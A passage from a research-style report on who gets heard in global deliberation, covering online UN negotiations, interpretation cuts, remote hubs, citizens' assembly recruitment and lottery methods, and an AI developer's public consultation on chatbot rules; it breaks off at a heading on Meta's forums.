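When decisions require consensus, a country that loses its connection to an online meeting still has some power. In the online talks on the UN biodiversity convention, technical failures kept the African Group from participating fully, so it reserved its position on key items. It also refused to remove all the square brackets, which mark wording that governments have not agreed, because it feared it could not reopen the text later. *Conference Diplomacy in the Era of COVID*, by Pipart and Earsom, bases this account on meeting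 reports and six interviews with negotiators and officials. A delegation that lost its connection at the AI Dialogue would not have this leverage.

In June 2021, the least developed countries and small islands were willing to work online, even though they were at the greatest disadvantage there. Belize called the format viable when governments could not meet in person, and blamed the slow progress on the nature of the negotiations. The objections to meeting online came mainly from other states. Saudi Arabia, speaking for the Arab Group, complained of dropped connections and opposed any further virtual work. India, speaking also for Brazil, South Africa and China, said that virtual discussions were not conducive to negotiation. Argentina, with Brazil and Uruguay, insisted on taking decisions in person.

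The most likely explanation is that countries threatened by climate change had more to lose from delay than from a bad connection. An experienced delegate told the Earth Negotiations Bulletin that those who wanted to delay "simply had additional tools to use". Complaints about technology are therefore hard to interpret. The IIED survey shows that the problems were real, but a government that dislikes where a text is heading can also use connection problems as an excuse to delay it.

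Small states also gained from the online format. In 2020 the least developed countries and the small islands each convened a high-level climate summit. IIED says cost would have prevented both from happening in person. As hosts they could shape the agenda, which a travel grant to someone else's summit would not have let them do.

Negotiators mainly missed the private conversations. *COVID-19 and the BBNJ negotiations* (Langlet, Vadrot and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey of people involved in talks on a treaty to protect life in the high seas. Of the 105 who completed the questionnaire in May 2020, 87% thought online communication could partly replace personal meetings, but most still wanted to return to a physical room for the formal negotiations. They said quiet talks over coffee build trust, and that a proposal is easier to ignore or block when nobody is looking at you across a table.

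Langlet and colleagues had many European respondents but few African ones, and their questionnaire was only in English, so the people with the worst connections and the weakest English are probably missing from the results. Respondents from Oceania reported the most harm, with 85.7% describing a negative effect on their work and 71.4% doing less of it. Those percentages would fit a group of only seven people, with six reporting the first and five the second.

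Online negotiation seems to work better in small groups that already trust each other. Governments held a full yearly meeting on the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, by video. Delegates there often call themselves an "ozone family", but even they ran into trouble over the budget in 2020, when the United States argued that the final decision was too important and intricate to adopt without meeting face to face. IISD's *State of Global Environmental Governance 2020* also found that most substantive decisions that year came from smaller bodies concerned with carrying out existing agreements.

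The Dialogue doesn't negotiate a text, so many of these objections don't apply to it. A three-minute statement made online from Nampula could go into the co-chairs' record on the same terms as one made in the room. But a hybrid meeting could still favour rich countries. Nazareth, Shawoo and Kim (2022), in *Enhancing resilience to global crises in the UNFCCC climate arena*, interviewed 14 experienced delegates, observers and UN staff, some of whom feared that people from rich countries would attend in person while people from poor countries joined online. Only those attending in person could talk to the co-chairs at lunch. Organisers could also report high attendance from the Global South and so have less reason to pay for flights from there.

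Officials who join from home may have to keep doing their normal jobs during the meeting, whereas a trip abroad takes them out of the office. Nazareth and colleagues heard from negotiators who handled other duties during online sessions, because many poorer governments have no team that works only on climate.

### Ten in the morning, somewhere

The table below shows the local times in four cities for the UN's usual three-hour sessions, which start at 10:00 and 15:00 at the venue. The New York rows apply to the Dialogue in May 2027 and the Geneva rows to any meeting there in June.

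| Session | Geneva | Nairobi | Suva | Lima |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York, 10:00–13:00 | 16:00–19:00 | 17:00–20:00 | 02:00–05:00, next day | 09:00–12:00 |
| New York, 15:00–18:00 | 21:00–00:00 | 22:00–01:00 | 07:00–10:00, next day | 14:00–17:00 |
| Geneva, 10:00–13:00 | 10:00–13:00 | 11:00–14:00 | 20:00–23:00 | 03:00–06:00 |
| Geneva, 15:00–18:00 | 15:00–18:00 | 16:00–19:00 | 01:00–04:00, next day | 08:00–11:00 |

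The first hour of the New York afternoon session is the only hour of the day that falls between 7 a.m. and 11 p.m. in New York, Geneva, Nairobi and Suva. A Fijian official who followed the whole Dialogue from Suva would start at 2 a.m. and finish at 10 a.m., two days in a row. When Geneva hosts, officials in Nairobi can follow at convenient hours because of geography, regardless of funding.

Organisers who schedule online meetings at fairer hours for the Pacific lose attendance. Asia-Pacific delegates had to join early online sessions of the biodiversity convention's scientific body after midnight, including the small groups where governments settle difficult wording. When the organisers moved some meetings to hours that suited the region better, participation almost halved, according to Pipart and Earsom. An organiser who wants the largest possible turnout will therefore keep choosing hours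 that are bad for Pacific delegates.

The climate talks instead set their hours by a different time zone each week, so that the same people weren't always up at night. For some reports, the ozone secretariat recorded the presentation in advance and held the question session three times, on three days, at hours suited to different parts of the world. Repeating a session works well for briefings but badly for bargaining, because a delegation has to attend all three sessions, whatever the hour, to hear all the replies. The Dialogue is too short for a weekly rotation, but the co-chairs could run each thematic discussion twice, twelve hours apart, and draw on both when they write the summary.

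### Where the interpreters are missing

The UN interprets its main sessions into six official languages, but a text also passes through several stages without interpreters, which leaves French and Spanish speakers less well served than English speakers. Negotiators usually edit drafts in English, on a screen. Translations arrive later, when other delegations may already have reacted. Breakout groups, where people trade one phrase for another, often have no interpreters. When a session overruns, Pipart and Earsom note, delegates in the room sometimes agree to carry on after the interpreters leave.

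A Togolese delegate told UNfairplay that slow translation into French was a significant handicap, and that English-speaking Africans may be more active in the African Group because of it. Another delegate estimated that some African colleagues understood "around 60%" of what people said and couldn't express their ideas in English at all. These are individual impressions from a small survey. They probably understate the problem, because the interviewers noticed that some people who denied any difficulty with language visibly struggled with the questions.

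More than a decade later, Nazareth and colleagues heard much the same. A negotiator for a bloc from the Global South said that delegates' English and French greatly affect how well they can negotiate. A representative of the climate secretariat replied, in effect, that informal meetings are hard to cover with interpreters because so many happen at once. Holding fewer meetings at the same time would therefore make interpretation easier to provide, and it would also help small delegations.

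Moving online made English more dominant in at least one case. A study of the high-seas talks, cited by Pipart and Earsom, describes English as the "de facto" language of the online work between sessions and found that only a limited number of states took an active part. Much of that work was in writing, though, and some delegates who can't keep up with fast spoken English may do better with a day to draft a comment.

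All this evidence comes from what delegates and observers report. A firmer test would count how often the same delegates speak in sessions with and without interpreters, then check whose wording stayed in the final text. Organisers already have the speakers' lists and drafts needed for this.

### Fewer interpreters since 2025

The UN has been cutting language services just as governments expect it to run worldwide discussions about AI. Its proposed regular budget for 2026 was $3.238 billion, 15.1% less than the year before, according to DevelopmentAid's *UN faces $1.6 billion shortfall as budget cuts deepen*. Late payments by member states worsened its cash shortage.

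Under its austerity measures, the UN provides interpreters only during official hours, 10:00 to 18:00, and budgets for 55 interpreted meetings a week, according to Ynetnews' *Impoverished UN moves to 'austerity measures' after Trump turns of cash tap*. With a morning and an afternoon session each weekday, 55 meetings would fill five or six rooms. Slator's *United Nations Lacks Funds to Ensure Language Accessibility* reports that the UN has also sharply cut sign-language interpreting and live captions, and limited document translation. Captions matter most to deaf participants, but they also help anyone who understands written English better than spoken English, especially over a bad connection.

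In February 2026, countries at the UN Human Rights Council in Geneva protested against a decision to suspend accessibility services and limit interpretation, Jefford (2026) reported in *Daily Brief*. Such protests sometimes work. The UN restored full accessibility for one session of its committee on the rights of people with disabilities, according to the International Disability Alliance's *After days of uncertainty, full accessibility guaranteed for 34th session*. The Alliance wants full accessibility at all UN meetings, along with webcasts and proper hybrid participation.

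Human Rights Watch's *UN Takes Key Step to Ease Financial Crisis Fueled by US, China* (2026) warned in July that the UN's financial crisis would continue as long as the two largest contributors failed to pay in full and on time. It is less clear whether the cuts have also reduced remote access. But the limit on hours directly affects remote participants, because an extra session timed to suit Suva would fall outside the interpreters' working day in New York or Geneva.

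Machine interpretation, in which software translates speech as people talk, could help in breakout groups that have no interpreters. It could also help speakers of Portuguese and other languages that the UN's interpreters don't cover. An average accuracy score would be a poor guide to whether it is good enough. In a negotiation, confusing "shall" with "should" does more damage than garbling a paragraph of thanks, and a delay of several seconds can make a delegate miss the chance to object before the chair moves on. A useful trial would put the software in real working groups, with varied accents and poor microphones, and have bilingual observers record every error that changed a position. It would also need to test each language separately, because developers have far less recorded speech to train the software on in a language such as Makhuwa than in French.

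### Joining from a shared room

Remote hubs, local sites where people gather to take part in a distant meeting, can fix several of these problems at once. For the June 2021 climate talks, members of the African Group met in Egypt, with support from the UN Development Programme, at a site with reliable power and internet. Someone was there to repair the connection when it failed, and delegates could agree on a position face to face before the group's speaker addressed the meeting.

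The hub in Egypt had space for about 90 people and took only lead negotiators, according to Pipart and Earsom. That is fewer than two for each of the 54 countries in the African Group. Those negotiators still had to travel, while everyone else stayed at home with whatever connection they had. The hub therefore reduced the inequality between Africa and Europe but created a new one within African delegations.

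Assessments of the hub are favourable but based on little evidence. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's reporters thought it helped with sudden technical problems. Nazareth and colleagues recommend building more hubs, possibly with money from the fund that pays for delegates' flights, and think regional groups could also use them to prepare before a conference. A proper evaluation would compare people at the hub with colleagues who joined from home, looking at how often each group spoke and how much of its wording was kept.

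For the Dialogue, a hub in Maputo might do more than flying in a few people. It could have a generator, a fast connection and one pair of interpreters working between English and Portuguese for the whole room, and nobody would need an American visa. Dozens of people could debate whether access to AI should come first, then choose someone to present the case. The co-chairs would need to reserve a place for the hub on the speakers' list, because otherwise the participants could only watch the webcast.

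A hub in Suva would still have to open at 2 a.m. for a morning meeting in New York. Whoever runs the hub also decides who can attend, as with delegations and travel grants.

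## Who accepts an invitation to a citizens' assembly, and how do their views differ from everyone else's?

Amélia, the invented radio organiser from Mozambique, couldn't apply to join a citizens' assembly, because the organisers write to people at random and only those who get a letter can volunteer. This removes several of the obstacles she faced at the UN, since nobody needs the right contacts to hear of the meeting or a foundation to sponsor them. But most people who get a letter ignore it. Those who reply tend to be better educated than their neighbours, and they may also hold different views on the assembly's topic.

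### How few people say yes

Usually only 2% to 5% of the people invited are willing to take part, according to Flanigan and colleagues, who spoke to several organisations that run assemblies. Some well-known assemblies had a slightly higher acceptance rate but then lost many of the people they had selected.

| Assembly | Agreed to take part, of those invited | Turned up, of those selected |
|---|---|---|
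| G1000, Belgium | 3% | 70% |
| Citizens' Assembly on Electoral Reform, British Columbia | 7% | 63% |
| Civic Forum, Netherlands | 8% | 52% |

Response rates also depend on whether they are calculated per letter or per eligible person. Climate Assembly UK wrote to 30,000 households and got 1,715 volunteers. That is 5.7% of the letters, but only 2.9% of the roughly 60,000 eligible people at those addresses. The same recruiter, the British non-profit Sortition Foundation, later got 344 volunteers from 20,000 letters for an assembly on British democracy and 253 from 15,000 for one on the arts in Coventry. Both come to 1.7% of letters (Gill and Lord, *Diversity, inclusion and intersectionality*).

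Some people are never invited because they are missing from the lists that organisers use. Austria and the Nordic countries can draw names from a national population register, but Britain and the United States have none, so organisers there use postal lists. Gölz, Maly and colleagues note in *City Sampling for Citizens' Assemblies* (2025) that such lists under-represent rural areas, Hispanic households and households that don't speak English, among others.

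In Germany each municipality keeps its own register and organisers have to ask each one for access, so they can write to only a limited number of places. For a national assembly on nutrition, organisers wanted to send 20,000 letters to no more than 80 municipalities while giving every resident the same chance of getting one. Gölz and colleagues designed algorithms that achieve this by choosing the municipalities at random. If each chosen municipality receives 250 letters, a town with a thousandth of the population should be chosen in 8% of draws, so that on average it gets its fair share of 20 letters. Villages complicate the calculation because many municipalities are reluctant to let organisers write to more than about a tenth of their residents. This problem would be harder for a worldwide assembly on AI, which would have to combine good registers in some countries with poor ones or none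 in others.

More people drop out between the lottery and the first session, which may be months apart. *Alternates, Assemble! Selecting Optimal Alternates for Citizens' Assemblies* has figures from 25 assemblies, 22 in Canada and three in the United States. Young people, Indigenous people, racial minorities, people with the least education and people in less permanent housing dropped out at higher rates. The likely reasons include illness, sudden demands from an employer and childcare that falls through, all of which are harder to deal with on little money. A panel that met every quota at the lottery can therefore miss several by the time it convenes.

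Organisers usually keep some alternates to replace panel members who drop out. *Alternates, Assemble!* proposes choosing them according to who is likely to leave. If the panel's young renters are the most likely to leave, for example, the reserve list should include more of them. In tests on data from real assemblies, this method kept panels closer to their quotas than the usual methods did, and needed fewer alternates.

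### The shortage of people with little schooling

Gill and Lord compared the volunteers for the democracy and Coventry assemblies with the 2011 census for England and Wales. People with qualifications above school level were over-represented by a factor of 2.2 among the democracy volunteers and 2.0 among the Coventry volunteers. The share of volunteers with few or no qualifications was about 0.3 times the population's share for the democracy assembly and 0.4 times for the Coventry one. The true gaps are probably somewhat smaller, because the census was about ten years old and the population had become better educated since.

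Ethnicity seemed to matter mainly in combination with education. Among the democracy volunteers, highly educated people were over-represented to the same degree whatever their ethnicity. But non-white people with little education volunteered at only 0.16 times their expected share, a shortage about twice as severe as among white people. The Coventry volunteers didn't follow this pattern, although none of them was both black and without qualifications. These subgroups are too small to settle the matter, and Gill and Lord want data from more assemblies. If the pattern is real, separate quotas for ethnicity and education won't correct it, because they don't control how many people have each combination of traits.

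Organisers sometimes use postcodes as a substitute for asking about education, which can produce a misleading picture of who volunteers. The Sortition Foundation sends a fifth of its letters specifically to the most deprived 30% of areas, because fewer people there reply. Volunteers for the democracy assembly came from rich and poor areas in roughly the right proportions, but more than half of those from the deprived areas had qualifications above school level, compared with 27% of all people aged 16 and over in England and Wales. The extra letters had drawn replies mainly from the best-educated people in poor neighbourhoods. An AI company that consults people in many countries could make the same mistake if it reports how many countries took part but hears mostly from English-speaking graduates in each capital.

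Without quotas, an assembly drawn from a skewed pool of volunteers is also skewed. Lisbon's citizens' assembly did not use stratified selection. Its members more often had white-collar jobs and tended to have more formal education, much like elected politicians, according to *Who Participates in Deliberative Democracy (and Does it Matter)?*.

### What makes people more willing to come

About four in five Swiss communes hold local assemblies that any citizen may attend, so researchers there can ask people why they actually go or stay away. In three communes in the canton of Glarus, only 4% to 5% of voters usually attend, even though the assemblies set budgets and pass local laws. In autumn 2020, 2,710 voters there answered a survey about their reasons. Regular attendees were older than people who never went, more often male and more interested in local politics. They had also lived there longer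 and felt less uneasy about public speaking and open conflict. Both groups trusted the local government about equally, so distrust doesn't explain why people stayed away.

The survey included a conjoint experiment. Each respondent read descriptions of two imaginary assemblies, whose features varied at random, and picked the one they would rather attend, then did the same with a second pair. This let the researchers estimate how much each feature mattered. People preferred short meetings to long ones, weekday evenings to weekends, and important decisions to the approval of last year's accounts. They also preferred a lively debate that ended in agreement to an open dispute or no debate.

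To see what might attract people who rarely come, the researchers used respondents' traits to estimate each person's chance of not having attended in the previous five years. They called the 686 people with a chance of at least 50% "disengaged" and compared them with 1,359 "engaged" respondents. Both groups wanted similar things, but company mattered more to the disengaged. They were less willing to attend alone, and drinks and snacks after the meeting attracted them but not the engaged. A longer journey put off only the disengaged.

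Offering a gift, such as a voucher, made both groups less willing to come. The researchers suspect that people see attendance as a civic duty and dislike mixing it with material rewards. The finding may not apply to paying members of a citizens' assembly, because a voucher for one evening is very different from pay for several weekends of work. Respondents also had to choose one of two meetings, when in reality they could stay at home. In American research from 2010, cited by Haselmayer, an Austrian political scientist, people were more willing to attend a hypothetical session if it paid $25.

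Field experiments are better evidence, since people respond to a real invitation. In a working paper, *Representative Personalities?*, Bechtold, Gangl and colleagues (2024) tested different wordings of a letter inviting 14,999 Austrians to one-day assemblies about the lessons of the pandemic. The standard version asked for people's ideas and solutions. Another asked about their experiences, and a third stressed that every perspective counted, including those of people who had rarely been heard before. The third version raised acceptance by around 17% compared with the standard letter, at no extra cost. An increase of that size would take a 5% acceptance rate to just under 6%.

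The people who came still felt more in control of their own lives than the public did. On a five-point scale, assembly members averaged 3.95 and a sample of the public averaged 3.50. Members who had received the third letter scored about 0.13 points lower than those who had received the standard one, so the wording narrowed the gap a little.

Bechtold and colleagues also report that, contrary to their expectations, the new wording attracted better-educated people and put off the less educated. However, their published model has no separate term for education, and better-educated people accept more often regardless of the wording. The reported difference may therefore come from education itself rather than the wording.

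Another approach is to knock on doors. In 2023, nine canvassers tried to contact 1,224 households that had received invitations to a climate assembly in Southampton, England. Tabero, Khoban and colleagues chose clusters of addresses at random for canvassing, so that they could compare registrations with those from similar streets that got only the letter. The abstract of their paper, *Get out to Deliberate*, doesn't give the result.

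### Does pay bring in different people?

newDemocracy's *Financial Compensation for Citizens in Mini-Publics* (2020) argues that assembly members should receive money for their democratic work. The case is easy to see for someone who would lose a weekend's wages or have to hire a babysitter. But almost nobody seems to have tested the effect by offering pay or childcare to some people who get a letter and not to others.

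Austria's Good Council for Redistribution is the most informative single case. Marlene Engelhorn, an heiress who campaigns for wealth taxes, set it up in 2024 to discuss the distribution of wealth and to give away €25 million of her inheritance. The organisers invited 10,000 residents aged 16 and over to apply for 50 places. Each member received €1,200 for each of six weekends, about €360,000 in total for all 50. Austria's national climate assembly had paid €100 a weekend. The council's organisers also provided interpreters and childcare.

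Haselmayer (2025), in *Participation in the Good Council*, reports that 1,424 people registered, or 14.2% of those invited, compared with the 5% or so expected from earlier assemblies. Only two of the 50 people initially selected dropped out. Paying participants probably helped, but worldwide news coverage and the unusual chance to give away someone else's fortune may have helped too.

High pay did not make the volunteers representative of the population. Haselmayer compares each group's share of the volunteers with its share of the population, and the ratios imply that response rates differed widely between groups.

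| Group | Volunteers' share relative to population | Implied response rate |
|---|---|---|
| University degree | 2.27 | 32% |
| Compulsory schooling only | 0.38 | 5% |
| Highest quarter by income | 1.40 | 20% |
| Lowest quarter by income | 0.60 | 9% |
| Thinks wealth distribution is unfair | 1.15 | 16% |
| Thinks wealth distribution is fair | 0.55 | 8% |

The educational skew is about as large as in the two British pools, although the categories aren't identical. When offered €1,200 a weekend, Austrians with only compulsory schooling responded at about the rate organisers expect from the general public.

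The high response still made it much easier to fill the quotas. With 126 volunteers who had only compulsory schooling, the organisers could fill the 12 seats set aside for them with people of different ages, regions and incomes. A pool with the same skew but a third of the size would have included 42 such volunteers.

Haselmayer also asked 302 people who had registered why they wanted to take part. Almost all said that the topic interested them. Money was important to 42% of members and 29% of unselected volunteers, though some people may have been too embarrassed to admit that it mattered. Only 8% of unemployed people said that fair pay didn't matter at all, compared with 22% of employed people and 34% of pensioners. People with little interest in politics also cared more about the money. This supports the idea that pay attracts people who usually stay away. But everyone in the survey had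 already volunteered, so it can't show how many would have declined for €100, or how many other people declined despite the €1,200.

It would be fairly simple to test directly whether higher pay changes who volunteers. An organiser who sends 20,000 letters could mention a higher payment in half of them, chosen at random. If the higher offer raised acceptance from 4% to 5%, about 500 people would volunteer instead of 400, a difference too large to attribute to chance. The organiser could then compare the education and opinions of the two groups. Everyone selected could receive the higher rate, so that members are paid equally for the same work. An offer of childcare could be tested the same way, but with more letters, because only some recipients have young children.

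### From a pool of volunteers to a panel

Once people have volunteered, the organisers set quotas and then hold a lottery. The Good Council's quotas covered nine traits, including age, education, income and whether a person thought the distribution of wealth was fair, divided into 35 categories. A simple draw would almost never satisfy all the quotas. One alternative is to pick people one by one, favouring those who help to fill the remaining quotas, and to start again if the panel doesn't meet them. This can produce a balanced panel, but it gives some volunteers a much smaller chance of being chosen than others for no good reason.

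The Good Council used an algorithm called LEXIMIN to select a panel. The algorithm finds panels that meet every quota and gives each one a probability, so that the volunteer with the smallest chance of selection has as large a chance as possible. It then does the same for the volunteer with the next smallest chance, and so on. The organisers use those probabilities to draw one whole panel at random.

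In an invented example, seven people volunteer for a panel of two, which must have one man and one woman, and one graduate and one non-graduate. The volunteers are three graduate women, two non-graduate men, one non-graduate woman and one graduate man. Of the seven valid panels, six combine a graduate woman with a non-graduate man, and one combines the non-graduate woman with the graduate man.

| Volunteers | Chance if all seven panels are equally likely | Chance under LEXIMIN |
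|---|---|---|
| Three women with degrees | 29% each | 25% each |
| Two men without degrees | 43% each | 37.5% each |
| Woman without a degree, man with one | 14% each | 25% each |

LEXIMIN makes the panel with the remaining pair more likely, so everyone has at least a 25% chance. No lottery could raise that minimum without breaking a quota. The men without degrees still have a better chance than the others because the panel must include someone like them and few have volunteered.

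In the real case, the Good Council's members matched the population closely, with an average deviation of 1.5 percentage points across the 35 categories. But LEXIMIN makes chances as equal as possible among people who volunteered, and a person from a group that seldom volunteers may still have a small chance overall. The method from Flanigan and colleagues mentioned earlier, which gives reluctant types of people a better chance in the lottery, tries to correct this. If $q_i$ is the estimated chance that person $i$ volunteers when invited, and the panel has $k$ seats, the method picks that person from the pool with probability

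$$\pi_i = k \cdot \frac{1/q_i}{\sum_{j \in \text{pool}} 1/q_j}$$

The sum in the denominator is roughly the number of people invited, because someone with a 1% chance of volunteering stands in for 100 people like them. Climate Assembly UK invited 60,000 people to fill 110 seats. A volunteer with the average $q_i$ of 2.9% would have about a 6% chance in the lottery, while one with the lowest estimated value, 0.78%, would have about a 23% chance. Multiplying each figure by the person's chance of volunteering gives both the same overall chance of a seat once invited, about 0.18%.

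Organisers can't observe $q_i$ directly, and they usually know nothing about the people who ignored the letter. Flanigan and colleagues therefore compared the volunteers with 1,915 people from a general population survey. If graduates are much more common among volunteers than in the survey, they must be keener to volunteer. In a simulation based on these estimates, the selection method then in use gave some people less than half of an equal chance and others up to 1.3 times an equal chance. The new method brought everyone close to equality. However, it can correct only for traits recorded in both datasets, and a general survey may not have covered people's views on the assembly's topic.

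### A balanced panel with unusual opinions

*The Good Council* (Disslbacher, Haselmayer and colleagues, 2025) surveyed the council's members, 1,002 members of the public, and volunteers not chosen in its lottery. The difference between the unselected volunteers and the public shows the effect of self-selection. Because the lottery chose the members from among the volunteers, the difference between the members and the unselected volunteers shows the effect of taking part.

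The researchers scored support for taxing wealth as 1 if a person wanted both a wealth tax and an inheritance tax, 0.5 if only one, and 0 if neither. They adjusted the comparisons for the traits used for the quotas.

| Measure, from 0 to 1 | Public's average | Effect of self-selection | Effect of taking part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support for wealth and inheritance taxes | 0.76 | +0.11 | 0.00 |
| Knowing how much the richest 1% own | 0.09 | +0.05 | +0.31 |
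| Agreement with the group's most popular tax design | 0.31 | +0.11 | +0.41 |

Before the first session, the volunteers were more in favour of taxing wealth than the public and had been more active in politics. The Council's six weekends did not change their average view on taxing wealth. The volunteers also differed from other people of similar age, education and income, in ways that demographic quotas do not correct.

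The Council did base one quota on opinion, reserving 12 of the 50 seats for people who thought the distribution of wealth was fair, in line with their share of the population. The question of fairness was apparently too broad to remove the difference in views. About three-quarters of Austrians call the distribution unfair, but they disagree about whether to tax inheritances, and those who agreed with Engelhorn on taxes may have been especially keen to join.

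The size of the gap is uncertain. Only about 22% of the unselected volunteers agreed to take part in the research, and they may have been more committed than the rest. The survey of the public did not use a random sample either. Engelhorn's name on the invitation probably put off people who oppose wealth taxes, so an assembly with a neutral host might attract a more typical group. For the same reason, an assembly run by an AI company and one run by a group that wants to stop AI development could draw quite different volunteers from the same list of addresses.

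### Does discussion cancel out the difference?

Supporters of citizens' assemblies can reply that members' first opinions matter little because the purpose is to learn and think again. The Austrian results partly support this. After the Council, just over 40% of members knew roughly how much of the country's wealth the richest 1% own, compared with 15% of unselected volunteers. Most members also came to agree on a tax-free allowance of €1 million, which 87% chose for a wealth tax and 77% for an inheritance tax. Eight months later, members were still better informed than the unselected volunteers, and their views were still closer together.

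But discussion did not bring members closer to the public on whether to have such taxes at all. The estimated effect of taking part was almost exactly zero, with a margin of error of about 0.07 either way, so a small change is possible, but not one as large as the 0.11 from self-selection. On how much the richest 1% should own, taking part moved members slightly further towards equality (0.03), while self-selection accounted for 0.10. The 0.03 shift was small enough to be due to chance, and it had disappeared eight months later.

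Support had little room to rise, because the unselected volunteers already averaged 0.93 out of 1, but it could have fallen a long way. If learning the facts and hearing other arguments tends to bring unusual groups back towards the general view, this was a good opportunity for that to happen. Perhaps the members heard too few arguments from convinced opponents, in which case self-selection also limited how far the discussion could change their views.

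The organisers may have influenced even the agreement on a €1 million allowance, which was on the Council's website from the start and came up repeatedly in the sessions. Disslbacher and colleagues can measure the effect of the whole experience, but they can't separate the influence of the facts, the other members and the way the organisers presented the subject.

This evidence comes from one assembly, and only about 38 members answered the survey immediately after it ended. Discussion might change people's views on AI much more, because many have no settled opinion on questions such as who should test a model before its release, whereas Austrians had argued about wealth taxes for years. The safest way to find out is to copy the Austrian design, which requires little more than surveying the unselected volunteers as well as the members and the public.

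### Quotas on opinion

Sweden's first two national panels suggest that better recruitment can narrow the gap between members' views and the public's. The Swedish Food Agency recruited a panel on healthy and sustainable diets with quotas for geography and demographic traits. A later climate assembly also had quotas for voting intention, across eight parties, and for how worried people were about the climate. In *Who's in the Room?*, Daw compared each panel's views before any discussion with national survey answers to the same questions.

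| | Food panel | Climate assembly |
|---|---|---|
| Quotas | geography, demographic traits | the same, plus voting intention and climate worry |
| Pay | lower | higher |
| Questions on which members differed from the public | 9 of 16 (56%) | 3 of 26 (12%) |

Members of the food panel were more worried about the climate than the public was, and more in favour of government intervention. The climate assembly's views were much closer to the public's, differing on three of 26 questions. That is not many, since about one question would show a difference by chance if the two groups were identical and the test used the conventional 5% threshold.

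Opinion quotas are a plausible explanation, but the climate assembly also paid more and covered a different topic, and Daw asked its members different questions. Some of those questions probably overlapped with the quotas, since an assembly chosen to match the public's level of worry about climate change is likely to give typical answers about climate policy. The panel was also small, so the test may have missed a real difference.

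The three remaining differences make sense for a group of volunteers. Members were keener than the public on involving citizens in climate policy, felt more able to do something about the climate themselves, and were more inclined to expect the green transition to create jobs. An assembly will always have trouble recruiting people who think assemblies are pointless. This may do little harm on most topics, but it could matter for AI governance if the assembly has to decide how much say the public should have over AI companies.

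The strongest climate sceptics were missing from both Swedish panels. Climate Assembly UK also struggled to recruit people who were "not at all concerned" about climate change. Judging by their proportional share of the seats, about 3,500 of the 60,000 people reached by the letters held that view, but only four volunteered. That is roughly one in 900, compared with one in 35 of everyone invited. At that rate, the organisers would have had to reach nearly 100,000 people to fill this group's seats, and every volunteer from the group would have been given a seat without a lottery. When so few people volunteer, those who do may also be untypical of others who share their view.

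The public seems to care whether the balance of opinion in an assembly matches that of the population. In late 2022, researchers asked 1,308 people in Ireland to read about an imaginary decision on a basic income that always went against their own preference. People considered the process fairer if an assembly that matched the population had advised parliament first. This improvement roughly halved if the assembly over-represented the other side by five percentage points, and it disappeared at 20 points. Organisers seldom publish figures on this balance, so the public may not notice an imbalance unless a critic points it out.

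The organisers of an assembly on AI would have to decide which opinion to balance. Balancing levels of concern about AI may leave views on policy unbalanced, because two equally worried people can want opposite things, such as a ban on powerful models and faster development by their own government. The Good Council's quota on fairness failed to balance views on taxes for a similar reason. A quota based on a question closer to the decision, such as whether regulators should be able to stop a company from releasing a model, would do more to prevent this. The organisers would also need a recent survey to set the quotas, because opinions about AI can change in the months between the invitation and the first session.

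## Whose values did AI developers collect when they consulted the public?

AI developers consult the public much faster than the organisers of citizens' assemblies do. They usually recruit through survey companies or online work platforms, where people have already signed up, rather than by posting thousands of letters. Participants vote on short statements, rank a chatbot's replies or discuss proposals over video.

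AI developers first train a language model, the system that produces a chatbot's replies, on a huge amount of text. They then adjust the model's behaviour by showing it which replies people prefer or by giving it written rules. Public input can change the preferences or the rules.

### Voting on a chatbot's rules

In 2023 Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project asked 1,002 American adults what rules a chatbot should follow. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes how they then trained a model on the answers. A survey company recruited people to match the adult population on age, gender, income and region, but its tools did not let the researchers match on race.

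The researchers also excluded anyone who had neither read about generative AI nor discussed it with family or friends, because pilots without this filter had produced poor data. They assumed the filter would not bias the sample much, since 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT by March 2023. But 42% had not, and people can have firm views on whether a machine should give medical advice without having followed news about chatbots.

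Participants used Polis, an online tool that shows one statement at a time and lets people agree, disagree or pass. They could also add statements for others to vote on, but only after casting 30 votes, which reduced duplicates and nonsense. The researchers supplied 21 starting statements because pilot participants who saw no examples were confused about what to write. Participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, about 38 votes per person.

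Moderators kept 275 statements. They removed duplicates, abuse and requests that they thought written principles could not deliver, such as "The AI should report illegal activity". The other participants therefore could not vote on that idea.

Polis groups voters by how they vote and ignores who they are. It treats each person's votes as a row of numbers and finds the two directions in which people differ most. This gives everyone a position on a flat map, and a clustering algorithm then divides the map into groups of people who vote alike. In this case it found two groups, one nearly twice the size of the other. Each statement $s$ received a score for "group-aware consensus", which multiplies together the estimated share of each group $g$ that agrees:

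$$\text{GAC}(s) = \prod_{g} P(\text{agree} \mid g, s)$$

Suppose that 95% of the larger group and 50% of the smaller one agree with a statement. About 80% of all voters support it, but it scores 0.475, below the cut-off of 0.723. A statement could reach the cut-off with about 85% support in both groups.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) criticises the process as a kind of majority rule. Multiplying the groups' agreement rates does give the smaller group something close to a veto, but it protects only minorities that Polis detects as a group. If 3% of participants used screen readers and were spread evenly across both groups, a statement they all opposed could drop from 0.81 to about 0.76 and still pass.

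The researchers set the cut-off so that the public's list would contain 95 ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own rules for Claude, because they thought training was more likely to work with a list of similar length. They merged similar statements, so an idea that many people had suggested counted only once. They also turned each statement into an instruction, so "AI should be respectful", for example, became "Choose the response that is most respectful". During training, an AI judge used these instructions to choose one reply from each pair, and the model learned from its choices. The instructions included no rule for cases where two of them conflicted.

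About half of the public's ideas overlapped with Anthropic's. The public put more emphasis on objectivity and on making chatbots accessible to disabled people. In all nine categories of a standard test, the model trained on the public's rules showed less social bias than the one trained on Anthropic's. The two did about equally well in maths and language. They differed only in their rules, so the comparison is fair, though Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of how closely either model followed its rules. Anthropic later added one principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights, to the rules for Claude 3.

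On political questions, the model trained on the public's rules gave answers slightly less like those of Americans, from the most conservative to the most liberal. Huang and colleagues think this is because the model more often declined to give opinions. People who ask for an impartial chatbot may not want one that shares their views, so a model can follow the public's rules without matching the public's opinions.

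### Meta's weekend forums

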